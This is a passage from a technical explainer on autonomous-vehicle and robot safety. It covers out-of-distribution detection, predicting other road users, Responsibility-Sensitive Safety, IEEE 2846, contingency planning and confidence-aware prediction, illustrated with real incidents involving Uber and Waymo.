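Suppose a car was trained in clear weather, and engineers want a detector to flag fog. Some images taken in very light fog look just like clear ones, so no boundary between the two groups can be right every time. Even if the groups never overlapped, a boundary that worked for fog might fail for snow, and engineers could not work out from the clear-weather training images which other conditions the detector would need to flag.

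Fang and colleagues proved that, in several general settings, no training method can guarantee a detector close to the best possible one for every kind of unfamiliar input. They also found narrower conditions in which learning is possible, so these detectors can still be useful. But a developer who relies on one in a safety case has to justify the restrictions that make it work, rather than claim that the car recognises anything unfamiliar.

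Unfamiliar images can also affect learned body models. Rezvani and colleagues (2025) report that image noise degrades these models. If a robot estimates the position of its arm from a camera, noise may look like a change in the arm. The image alone may not show whether the arm has bent or the camera has got worse, so the robot needs another measurement, such as one from a sensor in each joint.

### Most alarms can be false even with a good detector

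Suppose that one input in 10,000 is beyond a car's competence, and that a detector catches 99% of these and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. Out of a million inputs, 100 are beyond the car's competence. The detector catches 99 of them, misses one, and raises 9,999 false alarms.

| | Beyond competence | Within competence |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 9,999 |
| No alarm | 1 | 989,901 |

Only 99 of the detector's 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are correct. If the car processes ten images a second, it gets a false alarm every ten seconds on average, although in practice false alarms would tend to come in clusters.

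A car can't make an emergency stop every ten seconds. Its developers can raise the alarm threshold, but the detector will then miss more dangerous inputs. They can require a second detector to agree. If it is as good as the first and its errors are independent, about half of the joint alarms are correct, and the pair catches 98% of the dangerous inputs. Or they can choose a mild response, such as slowing slightly, so that a false alarm does little harm. That seems the most practical option where a small reduction in speed is enough to restore a safety margin.

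The proportion of correct alarms also depends on how often the car meets inputs beyond its competence. If these make up one input in 100, perhaps during a storm, half of the same detector's alarms are correct. A developer therefore needs to know this frequency, but the rarest and most serious kinds of input are the hardest to count.

### Predicting failure directly

An unfamiliar input does not always lead to failure. A car may have no trouble with a strangely painted lorry and then miss a pedestrian who looks ordinary. Some researchers therefore try to predict failures directly instead of detecting unfamiliar inputs.

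In *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2020), Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues trained a predictor on test drives in which control had passed back to the human driver, aiming to warn of the next such event up to seven seconds ahead. This approach makes good use of data that developers already collect, but it works best for failures that resemble earlier ones. NHTSA examined 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise vehicles and pedestrians, and only five involved a collision with a pedestrian, which is too few to train a predictor well on what happens after a collision.

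In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained a failure detector on the internal values of vision-language-action models that control robots, using both successful and failed attempts. They set the alarm threshold with conformal prediction and also tested the detector on tasks that were not in its training data. The approach is promising because different tasks seem to produce some of the same internal signs of failure, though developers still need recorded failures to train the detector.

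Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, looked for two kinds of failure. In the first, the robot's successive plans are inconsistent, which a statistical test can detect quickly. In the second, the robot makes consistent plans but keeps repeating a useless action, so they used a vision-language model to judge from images whether it was making progress. The two detectors together caught 18% more failures than either did alone.

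The second detector is slower, which matters less for a robot putting away dishes than for a car. The Cruise car began its second movement about a twentieth of a second after it stopped. A monitor that took several seconds to detect a problem would have been too late, unless the car had to wait for the monitor's clearance before moving.

### A fleet that depended on remote staff

Conditions outside a car can also limit what it can do. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to a large part of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Some Waymo taxis stopped at junctions and held up traffic, and the company suspended its service.

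Waymo's account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), explains that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they drove through more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff requests to confirm a decision, and the outage produced so many requests at once that staff could not answer them all promptly. Waymo acknowledged that the delays added to congestion.

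This can happen quickly. Suppose 800 cars each request help once every two hours, and each request takes a member of staff 30 seconds. The fleet makes 400 requests an hour, enough to keep three or four people busy. If every car starts requesting help once every three minutes, the fleet makes 16,000 requests an hour and needs about 133 people to answer them. Each car still has a working connection, and its model of itself correctly includes the ability to request help, but whether help arrives in time now depends on how many other cars are requesting it.

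On this account, the fleet may have misjudged its dependence on remote staff. Waymo wrote that it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during early deployment and was adapting them to the fleet's current size. It also planned to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the queue, but the cars would then make more of these decisions without a human check. Waymo would need evidence that the cars decide correctly often enough at dark junctions, including when a pedestrian or another driver does not treat the junction as a four-way stop.

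## How a machine predicts other road users and what it assumes of them

A car with good brakes and an accurate record of their condition still has to predict whether the driver on its left at a dark junction will stop. Similarly, a car approaching a crossing at 50 km/h can measure the position and speed of a woman walking towards the kerb, but it can only predict where she will be in three seconds. Developers have three main ways to make such predictions.

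| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What a safety case can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned forecast | Her recent movement, the map, and the people and vehicles near her | Several possible paths, each with a probability | The forecasts were right at a measured rate on data like those the car will meet |
| Goal-seeking model | What she wants, and what the car might do | The action that suits her best, or a probability for each action | She will probably respond as predicted, if the model has her goals right |
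| Worst-case limits | Her position and speed, and limits on how she can move | Every place she could reach | A car that stays clear of those places won't hit her while she keeps within the limits |

A developer can combine these methods, for instance by planning with a learned forecast and then checking the plan against worst-case limits. The developer still has to separate the two claims in the safety case, because a forecast's record is evidence of how often something happens, while a worst-case limit supports a proof that holds only if nobody exceeds the limit.

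### Forecasts learned from recorded motion

The simplest forecast, which needs no learning, is that a pedestrian will keep walking in the same direction at the same speed. This works for half a second or so but often fails at a kerb, where people stop. Developers therefore train neural networks on recordings of traffic, which show what everybody did next. The network typically receives the last second or two of each person's movement along with a map, and training adjusts it until its predicted paths resemble the recorded ones.

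A network that outputs only one path predicts poorly when a pedestrian at the kerb might either stop or cross. Suppose half the people in the recordings stopped and half crossed at 1.4 metres per second. The single prediction with the smallest average squared error is that she will cross at 0.7 metres per second, which hardly anybody does. Developers avoid this by having the network output several paths, each with a probability, for example a 70% chance that she stops, 28% that she walks across and 2% that she runs.

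Testers often score such a network by how far its closest path was from the real one. This shows whether the right path was on the list, but not whether its probability was sensible. A network that gave running a probability of 0.01% would score as well as one that gave it 2%, though a planner might ignore the possibility in the first case and slow down in the second. A safety case therefore also needs evidence that the probabilities are calibrated. Conformal prediction can add a margin around each path, but the margins and the calibration evidence apply only to people and streets like those in the recordings.

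Some forecasts also ignore how the car's actions affect other road users. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes LookOut, a 2021 method that predicts several futures and plans for them but assumes that other road users will follow their forecast paths whatever the car does. Later methods make a separate forecast for each plan the car is considering.

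### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Worst-case limits don't depend on guessing what the woman wants, but developers need a basis for setting them. IEEE (2022), the engineering association, collected published figures for pedestrians' speed, including maximums of 1.8 metres per second for walking in a laboratory and 12.4 for running, about the top speed of a champion sprinter. In the 2.9 seconds before the car reaches the crossing, she could cover about 5 metres at the lower speed or 36 at the higher. A car that allowed for sprinters would have to slow down for everybody within 36 metres of the crossing, so developers need limits stricter than what people are physically capable of.

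Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a way to set them. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), came from the driving-technology company Mobileye. It starts from the legal duty of care, under which a driver must take reasonable care but need not prepare for everything others might conceivably do. It turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

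- Don't hit the car in front.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't insist on right of way if the other driver hasn't given it.
- Be careful where you can't see far.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

RSS is meant to ensure that a car never *causes* an accident and can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in an accident, because a car with traffic on every side can't escape if a neighbouring car swerves into it.

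In the case of one car following another, the following car must leave enough room to stop even if the lead car suddenly brakes as hard as the model assumes it can. The minimum distance *d* is:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *w*² / (2*B*)

Here *v* is the following car's speed, *w* is the lead car's speed, *ρ* is the response time, and *a* is the following car's maximum acceleration during that time. The following car then brakes at *b* or harder, and the lead car brakes at no more than *B*. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

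Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The following car has a response time of 1 second, during which it may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. It then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, and the lead car brakes at 8.

1. During the response time, the following car covers 20 + 1 = 21 metres and reaches 22 metres per second.
2. To stop from that speed it needs another 22² / 8 = 60.5 metres.
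3. The lead car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 metres.
4. The minimum distance is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

The proof that this is enough works by induction. The following car starts at a safe distance. When the gap shrinks to the minimum, the car still has enough room, even in the worst permitted case, to respond late, brake at 4 metres per second squared and stop behind the lead car. It keeps braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, without having hit anything, and the same reasoning applies the next time the gap becomes too small. The car can do this calculation separately for each vehicle around it and obey the strictest result, because the rules Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose don't require a lead car to speed up when somebody approaches fast from behind. If they did, the lead car could be required to accelerate and brake at the same time.

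Now suppose the lead car hits an obstacle and slows at 20 metres per second squared. It stops in 10 metres instead of 25, so the following car needs a gap of 71.5 metres but has only 56.5. If the following car does only the minimum the rules require, it hits the lead car at about 11 metres per second (39 km/h).

The following car might still avoid the collision. If it didn't accelerate during the response time and then braked at 5 metres per second squared, it would stop within 60 metres and have 66.5 metres available. But the proof would no longer guarantee this, and the outcome would depend on luck or good brakes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails if the lead car brakes harder than assumed.

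The formula also depends on the car's model of itself. If the following car is on a patch of ice and can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, while the lead car has reached dry road and brakes at 8, the minimum distance is 117 metres. A car that doesn't detect the ice will calculate 56.5 metres and treat that as safe.

More rigorous mathematics doesn't remove these conditions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses theorem-proving software to check a proof of the rules for following and braking, and turns the verified model into code for simulation. Monitors then test whether the simulated cars move as the model assumes, which the proof alone can't show.

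Other worst-case methods also leave out some of what people could do. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes work by Althoff and colleagues, who calculate every area that other road users could reach, except by behaviour for which those road users alone would be to blame. Such methods can guarantee that a car won't cause a collision in the next second or two. To show that the car is acceptably safe, a safety case also needs evidence of how often other people exceed the assumed limits and what happens when they do, because a passenger can be injured in a crash that was somebody else's fault.

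### Who decides what is reasonably foreseeable

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the numbers in their formula, since a low limit on the lead car's braking makes the proof fail more often and a high one makes the car drive too cautiously for normal traffic. The standard IEEE 2846-2022, published in April 2022, covers the same choice for any model of this kind. Developers who follow it must consider a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users, which IEEE defines as behaviour that is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

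The standard's working group derived the assumptions from a set of common situations, such as following another vehicle, meeting a crossing pedestrian, or approaching a junction with a blocked view. For each kind of road user, it went through properties such as speed, acceleration, heading and response time, and asked which could bring that road user closer to the car. A developer has to set a limit on each relevant property. When the car is following another vehicle, the only limit required is on the lead vehicle's maximum braking.

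The standard gives that limit as a symbol, without a number, and sets no criteria for passing or failing a scenario. On IEEE's *WG* page, the working group excludes errors in perception and prediction from the standard's scope and says that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. In a 2022 presentation, the group nevertheless called it the only standard to provide a framework for acceptable risk. That claim seems overstated, because someone else has to supply the numbers that define acceptable risk.

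A regulator or the manufacturer sets the values for these assumptions, according to *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024), which also notes that the standard leaves open how the operational design domain should affect the assumptions. Regulators had set few such values by 2022. One German rule allowed developers to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared. Where no rule exists, the developer has to choose a value and justify it. IEEE (2024) has since issued a recommended practice, IEEE 3321, with approaches for choosing and validating values.

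Recorded traffic is an obvious source of values for these assumptions, but the values depend largely on which traffic was recorded. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, applied the standard's method to nearly three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen and took the most extreme value in each situation as the limit. In 328 cases of a car following another vehicle, the hardest braking by the vehicle in front was about 2.0 metres per second squared. That limit reflects calm weekday traffic on a campus, and harder braking is clearly foreseeable.

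The table shows the gap that different limits would require in the earlier example.

| Hardest braking assumed of the lead car | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| 2 m/s², the most seen on the campus | 6 m |
| 8 m/s², as in the worked example | 56.5 m |
| 10 m/s², the German assumption | 61.5 m |
| 20 m/s², after hitting an obstacle | 71.5 m |
| No limit, as if the lead car were standing still | 81.5 m |

(The 6 metres comes from a separate calculation, because the RSS formula assumes that the lead car can brake harder than the following one.)

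The choice of situation matters as well as the choice of street. Certad and colleagues found 4,416 cases of a pedestrian beside a car's path, a situation they defined as one in which the two paths are not expected to cross. None of the pedestrians moved sideways towards the car at more than 0.22 metres per second. People who stepped into the road belonged to a different situation, so the low figure is weak evidence of whether somebody on the pavement might do so.

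Cars from two manufacturers can also be unsafe around one another even if both companies follow the standard. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) points out that IEEE 2846 doesn't specify how the developer's own car should behave or guarantee that conforming cars will be safe together. Under the standard, one company could assume that the car ahead never brakes at more than 8 metres per second squared, while another builds a car that brakes at 10 in an emergency. The first company's car could then follow the second's 5 metres too closely.

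### The freezing robot problem

Limits that work on a road can leave a robot unable to move in a crowd, because pedestrians change direction more freely than cars. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the *freezing robot problem* in *Unfreezing the robot*. When the surroundings are complicated enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary evasive movements.

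Suppose two people 3 metres apart are walking towards a robot, and the robot's model allows each to step sideways at up to 1.8 metres per second. Together they could close the gap in less than a second. A robot 2 metres away, moving at 1 metre per second, can't rule out a collision, even though the two people will almost certainly keep walking straight. Each extra person adds another area to avoid, and these areas grow the further ahead the robot looks. Strictly, standing still isn't safe either, since somebody could walk into the robot, so the planner may have no permitted move.

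*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that a robot can freeze even with exact predictions of where each person is going. If a group is walking shoulder to shoulder down a corridor, their predicted paths leave no gap, so the robot tries to go around them, although they would let it through. In one run in a cafeteria, a robot collided with a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

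The forecasts don't allow for people making room. Trautman's solution, *interacting Gaussian processes*, predicts the paths of the people and the robot together. The software samples possible paths for all of them and gives more weight to combinations in which they keep their distance from one another. For example, two people may each move slightly aside while the robot passes between them. A separate forecast for each person would be unlikely to include this, because neither would have moved aside without the robot there.

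Trautman tested this in a Caltech dining hall at busy times, in 488 runs with several methods, using overhead cameras to track the diners. At densities approaching one person per square metre, a version that also allowed for people having several possible destinations did about as well as human operators steering the robot remotely. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as this version. A simpler planner that reacted to people's current movements was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

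These results are good evidence that cooperation helps a robot move through a crowd, at least when people can see it. But this robot, like the delivery robot that could run into a blind man, relies on people to step aside. The safety case therefore has to treat "people will make room" as an assumption, and the robot needs to detect in time when somebody hasn't moved. Robots may be able to rely on people less. *Frozone* (2020) describes a method intended to reduce freezing without assuming human cooperation, though only for crowds of up to about one person per square metre.

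### Planning to influence other drivers

A car can also choose an action because of the response it expects. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) argued in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* that cars that only predict other drivers and avoid them become defensive and hard to understand. In their method, the car models a human driver as pursuing goals and accounts for the driver's likely response when it plans.

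A *reward function* represents the driver's goals. It scores each action by adding up weighted features, such as progress and distance from other cars. Engineers find the weights through *inverse reinforcement learning*. They record people driving and look for the weights that would make the recorded actions the best available.

Suppose the car plans to merge into a small gap in front of a driver in the next lane. If she keeps her speed, the model gives her 4 for progress and −5 for being too close, a total of −1. If she brakes gently, it gives her 2 for progress and −1 for closeness, a total of 1. A driver who always chose the best action would brake. People are less consistent, so a common version of the model turns the scores into probabilities with softmax, the formula that classifiers use to calculate their confidence. That gives an 88% chance that she brakes and a 12% chance that she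 keeps her speed.

If she hasn't noticed the car, closeness no longer affects her choice. Keeping her speed scores 4 and braking scores 2, so the probabilities are reversed, and the merge that was likely to succeed will probably force somebody into an emergency manoeuvre. (The scores are invented for illustration.)

With this method, Sadigh and colleagues' car produced several tactics that nobody had programmed. It merged ahead of a human driver to slow them down, blocked two lanes to make them move to a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that they would go first. Results from a user study in a driving simulator suggest that the car could produce the intended changes in real people's driving as well as the modelled driver's.

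*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) extended the method so that the car could test a driver before relying on her. It might inch forward at an intersection to see whether she slowed down, which helps reveal whether she is attentive. This gave significantly better estimates of the driver than passive observation did. A car that planned for people's responses was also more efficient than one that treated them as moving obstacles.

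The method helps a car get through traffic, since a car that never expects anyone to yield can wait a long time to merge. A chapter in the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020) describes the resulting behaviour as more assertive and, in many settings, safer. But a user study can show that people usually respond as intended without showing how often they don't, and a safety case must account for those failures. If 88% of drivers brake, the car needs a plan for the 12% who don't. Relying on the driver behind to provide the safety margin is also hard to defend if she never agreed to it and may not have time to react.

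### Keeping a safe option open

*Contingency planning* means preparing for several possible futures without treating all of them as certain. In their review, Zheng and colleagues distinguish reactive methods, which choose a response once the car has established what is happening, from proactive ones, which prepare for the alternatives beforehand. At an intersection, a reactive car follows its normal plan until it detects another vehicle turning across its path, while a proactive car starts with a movement that lets it either continue or stop.

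Such a plan is shaped like a tree. The trunk is what the car will do while it can't yet tell the futures apart, and each branch is what it will do in one of them. The trunk has to be the same for every future, because otherwise the car would be planning as if it already knew which one was coming. The car carries out only the first action, then takes new measurements and plans again.

In the example of the woman approaching the crossing, suppose the car is 40 metres away at 50 km/h and it will take 1.5 seconds to become clear whether she is stopping. (For simplicity, the brakes act immediately.) If the car keeps its speed until then, it will need to brake at 5.0 metres per second squared to stop before the crossing. If it slows gently from the start, at 1.5 metres per second squared, it will be doing 42 km/h by then and will need to brake at only 3.2. On a slippery road that limits braking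 to 4, the car can stop in time only if it has slowed early. If the woman waits at the kerb, the car can speed up again and will have lost about a quarter of a second.

A car can use a forecast to decide how much to slow down, giving more weight to comfort and speed in the likelier outcomes, but it should still have a safe response to the unlikely ones. Zheng and colleagues treat the woman's decision as unresolved while both outcomes remain possible, even if one is much more probable. In practice, a developer may have to set a threshold for treating it as resolved, and they give 95% as an illustration. The choice of threshold affects safety as well as convenience, because even with perfectly calibrated forecasts, up to one prediction in 20 at that threshold will be wrong.

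Each branch of the plan must also end safely. A five-second plan can avoid any collision and still leave the car one second from hitting a wall. Developers can require each branch to end in a state from which the car has a proven way to remain safe, such as stopped clear of the junction. The proof still depends on the car's model of its brakes and on how other people behave after it stops.

The guarantee covers only the futures in the tree. If the car has prepared for the woman to stop or walk across, it may have no safe response to a cyclist emerging from behind a van. Adding more futures quickly increases the computation required. With three possible actions for each road user, five road users produce 243 combinations and ten produce 59,049, even if none of them switches to a different action later. Developers therefore have to discard branches and risk discarding a dangerous one.

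A planner can use learned forecasts to choose which branches to keep, but errors in the forecasts then carry over into the tree. CoPlanner, a learned planner in Zheng and colleagues' review, generates a shared first movement and several possible continuations. It does not guarantee that a safe plan will still exist at the next step, and it weights every future equally. A developer who uses contingency planning in a safety case has to justify leaving out some branches and show that the car has a safe response on the rest.

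## When the machine is wrong about others

If the car's model of others cannot represent something on the road, or predicts its behaviour wrongly, the car's contingency plans will leave out the dangerous branch. The table lists four kinds of these errors, each with a case from American roads.

| Error | What the model gets wrong | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Missing category | What the thing is | A pedestrian with a bicycle, Tempe, 2018 |
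| Wrong motion model | How it moves | A towed pickup, Phoenix, 2023 |
| Misread rule | What law or custom requires around it | School buses, Austin and Atlanta, 2025–26 |
| Unmodelled role | What somebody is there to do | Emergency scenes, 2026 |

### A pedestrian with a bicycle

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 70 km/h, with an operator behind the wheel who was supposed to take over in an emergency. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data.

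Uber's software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It predicted where an object would go from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. The software assigned no goal to an "other" object and treated it as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions.

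| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along that lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane beside the car's |
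| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the evidence of her sideways movement. When it kept a classification long enough to predict any movement, it used an assumed goal to predict that she would move along the lane instead of across it. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Doing so might not have been enough, because it assigned no goal to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. To predict that such a person would cross, it had to keep classifying them as a pedestrian and measure their speed.

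A simpler predictor that ignored object classes and only extrapolated her movement might have done better. The car was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before it hit her. Braking at 3 metres per second squared from there would have stopped it in about 67 metres.

With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected an emergency and then suppressed braking for a full second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The software was also not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe. The car hit her at 63 km/h. By a rough calculation, braking immediately at the software's maximum of 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed to about 28 km/h. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the impact speed would still have been about 56 km/h.

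The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB found that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed to the circumstances of the crash, including her long distraction. The car reported no sensor or system failure, so the problem was a functional insufficiency, not a fault.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and to brake hard even when it can't avoid a collision. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Whether or not that figure is right, keeping the earlier positions is clearly an improvement, because it lets a car respond to something crossing its path before identifying it.

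### A pickup that did not go where it pointed

In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had passengers, and nobody was hurt. Future Transport-News reports that the pickup was angled across a centre turn lane and a traffic lane. According to Waymo (2024), its software predicted the pickup's motion wrongly because the two trucks pointed in different directions.

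A vehicle under its own power moves roughly in the direction it faces, so a predictor can usually use its heading to estimate where it will go. Suppose a pickup is being towed along a road at 10 metres per second while facing 20 degrees to the left. A predictor that uses the pickup's heading will place it nearly 7 metres further left two seconds later, so the lane will seem to be clearing even though the pickup is still in it.

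The second collision matters for a safety case because cars with the same software tend to make the same errors. If one human driver misjudges a towed truck, the next may still judge it correctly. Waymo updated its fleet between 20 December and 12 January and then filed a recall, which KRTV reported could cover up to 444 vehicles.

A fix for towed trucks may not help with a car sliding sideways on ice, which also moves in a direction it isn't facing. A more general remedy is to have the software compare each prediction with what happens next and rely less on the model when the two differ.

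### Stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus with its red lights flashing while children get on or off. The difficulty for a driverless car is working out what it should do, since the motion of a stopped bus is easy to predict.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation for why its cars drove past stopped school buses. The cars had a feature to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted other road users' intentions. After that, some cars stopped for a school bus, determined that they were in its way, and drove on while its stop arm was still out. Waiting for a school bus and keeping out of its way are both sensible rules, but the new predictions led the cars to follow the wrong one. Tests of the predictor alone might not have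 revealed this, because the danger came from how the rest of the software used its output.

Waymo's first known incident was on 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and the company updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In December it recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

The Austin school district had recorded 23 incidents by late January 2026, some of them after the recall, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025. That count starts before the August release, so the release may not explain them all. Austin asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, emailed the company to ask whether it would comply.

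NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a different kind of failure. On 12 January in Austin, an empty Waymo car correctly stopped for an oncoming school bus. It then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan wrongly answered no, and the car, which had no protection against a wrong answer, drove past the extended stop arms.

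Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus. A network trained on recordings of that street might learn, accurately, that drivers often ignore school buses. This would help a car predict traffic but would be a bad guide to its own driving.

NHTSA has since opened a new inquiry into whether the recall worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and reports it, and school buses run much less during the summer holidays.

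### Emergency scenes

A police officer standing in a junction with her arm raised has the shape and speed of a pedestrian. A car can detect her, predict correctly that she will stay where she is, and then steer around her into the road she is closing. Its model doesn't include the fact that she is directing traffic or that her signal overrides a green light.

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers about driverless vehicles that had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The letter named no company, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) concluded that the target was Waymo, which declined to comment.

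Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's administrator, called the problem a "functional insufficiency" and said that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases". If he is right, developers can't treat them as a small leftover risk and have to improve the design or keep the cars away from such scenes. Even if only one trip in 10,000 passes an emergency scene, a fleet that makes 400,000 trips a week will pass 40 of them each week.

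The letter gives no figures, so it can't show how common the problem is. Collision statistics won't show it either, because a car can delay an ambulance without hitting anything.

Axios reported that NHTSA had not opened an investigation into the issue as of 15 July. The agency planned to meet developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) describes a bill, introduced after the letter, that would require emergency hotlines, coordination protocols and geofencing (electronically closing an area to the vehicles). Geofencing is attractive because a car that stays outside the area doesn't have to understand what everyone inside it is doing, but somebody has to set the boundary in the first minutes of an emergency, when responders are busiest. Axios suggests that companies could instead hire more remote staff to move cars out of the way,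 though the school-bus case shows that remote staff also make mistakes.

### Confidence-aware prediction

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, proposed a way for a robot to notice that its model of a person has stopped working. It starts from the assumption that people tend to choose actions that serve their goals:

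P(action) ∝ exp(*βQ*)

*Q* is a score for how well an action serves the person's assumed goal, and ∝ means "is proportional to". This is the softmax formula from the merging example with one addition, *β*, which controls how strongly the person favours the best action. If *β* is large, the person almost always takes the best action, and if *β* is zero, every action is equally likely.

The robot estimates *β* from a person's actions and uses the estimate to measure how well its model currently fits them, rather than treating *β* as a fixed trait. If someone keeps doing things that score badly, either they are behaving erratically or the robot is wrong about their goal. The robot can't tell which, but in both cases it should be less certain about what they will do next.

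Suppose a woman is walking towards a door and every half second she steps straight ahead, to the left or to the right. The step straight ahead has a *Q* of 0, and the other two have a *Q* of −1. To keep the sums short, the robot considers only two possibilities:

- If *β* is 4, the model fits well. She steps straight ahead with a probability of 96.5% and to each side with a probability of 1.8%.
- If *β* is 0.5, the model fits badly. She steps straight ahead with a probability of 45% and to each side with a probability of 27%.

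The robot starts 90% confident that the model fits well. Then she steps to the left. That step is about 15 times as likely if the model fits badly, so the robot's confidence falls to 37% under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

| | Confidence that the model fits well | Chance that her next step is to the left |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 4% |
| After one step left | 37% | 18% |
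| After two steps left | 4% | 26% |

If the robot avoids anywhere the person has more than a 5% chance of stepping next, it initially avoids only the space straight ahead of her. After she takes one step to the left, it avoids both sides as well. Its estimate of the chance that she will step right has risen as much as its estimate for left, because the robot has learned only that its model of her is poor, not why she turned.

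Fisac and colleagues tested the method on a small quadcopter flying near a walking person. In their main example, the person walks around a spill on the floor that isn't in the robot's model. A robot with a fixed, high *β* keeps predicting that the person will walk through the spill, and may fly into their actual path. A fixed, low *β* avoids this, but makes the robot take wide detours around people who are behaving normally. A robot that updates *β* can fly efficiently until the person does something unexpected, and then leave more room. The planner also allows for the furthest the quadcopter could stray from its planned path. The method limits the probability of a collision, but doesn't guarantee that none will happen.

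All this has to run fast enough to be useful in flight, and *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses hardware acceleration for the calculation.

The method can still react too late. If the woman in the example first takes ten steps straight ahead, the robot becomes almost certain that its model fits. She then has to take three steps to the left, instead of one, before the robot puts the chance of another left step above 5%. Those three steps take 1.5 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 21 metres. Developers can reduce the delay by giving older observations less weight, but the robot will then react more to small, harmless deviations.

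Sometimes a car can't observe a person before they enter its path. In January 2026, a girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near her school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo said in a statement quoted by Blad that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 27 km/h to under 10 km/h. No estimate of *β* could have helped before she appeared, so in that situation a car has to slow down because of what might be behind the SUV.

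Confidence-aware prediction seems best suited to errors like the one with the towed pickup, which kept moving in a direction the model did not predict. It would have been less useful in Tempe, where the software kept discarding the history that this method needs. It also wouldn't keep a car stopped for a school bus, since the car can predict the bus's path correctly and still misapply the law. In a crowd, a robot that loses confidence in its predictions about everybody around it may freeze.

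### People who react to the machine

Developers train and test predictors on recordings of how people behaved around earlier vehicles. If a new planner makes the car drive differently from those vehicles, people may respond differently, and the recordings become a worse guide to how people will behave around the car.

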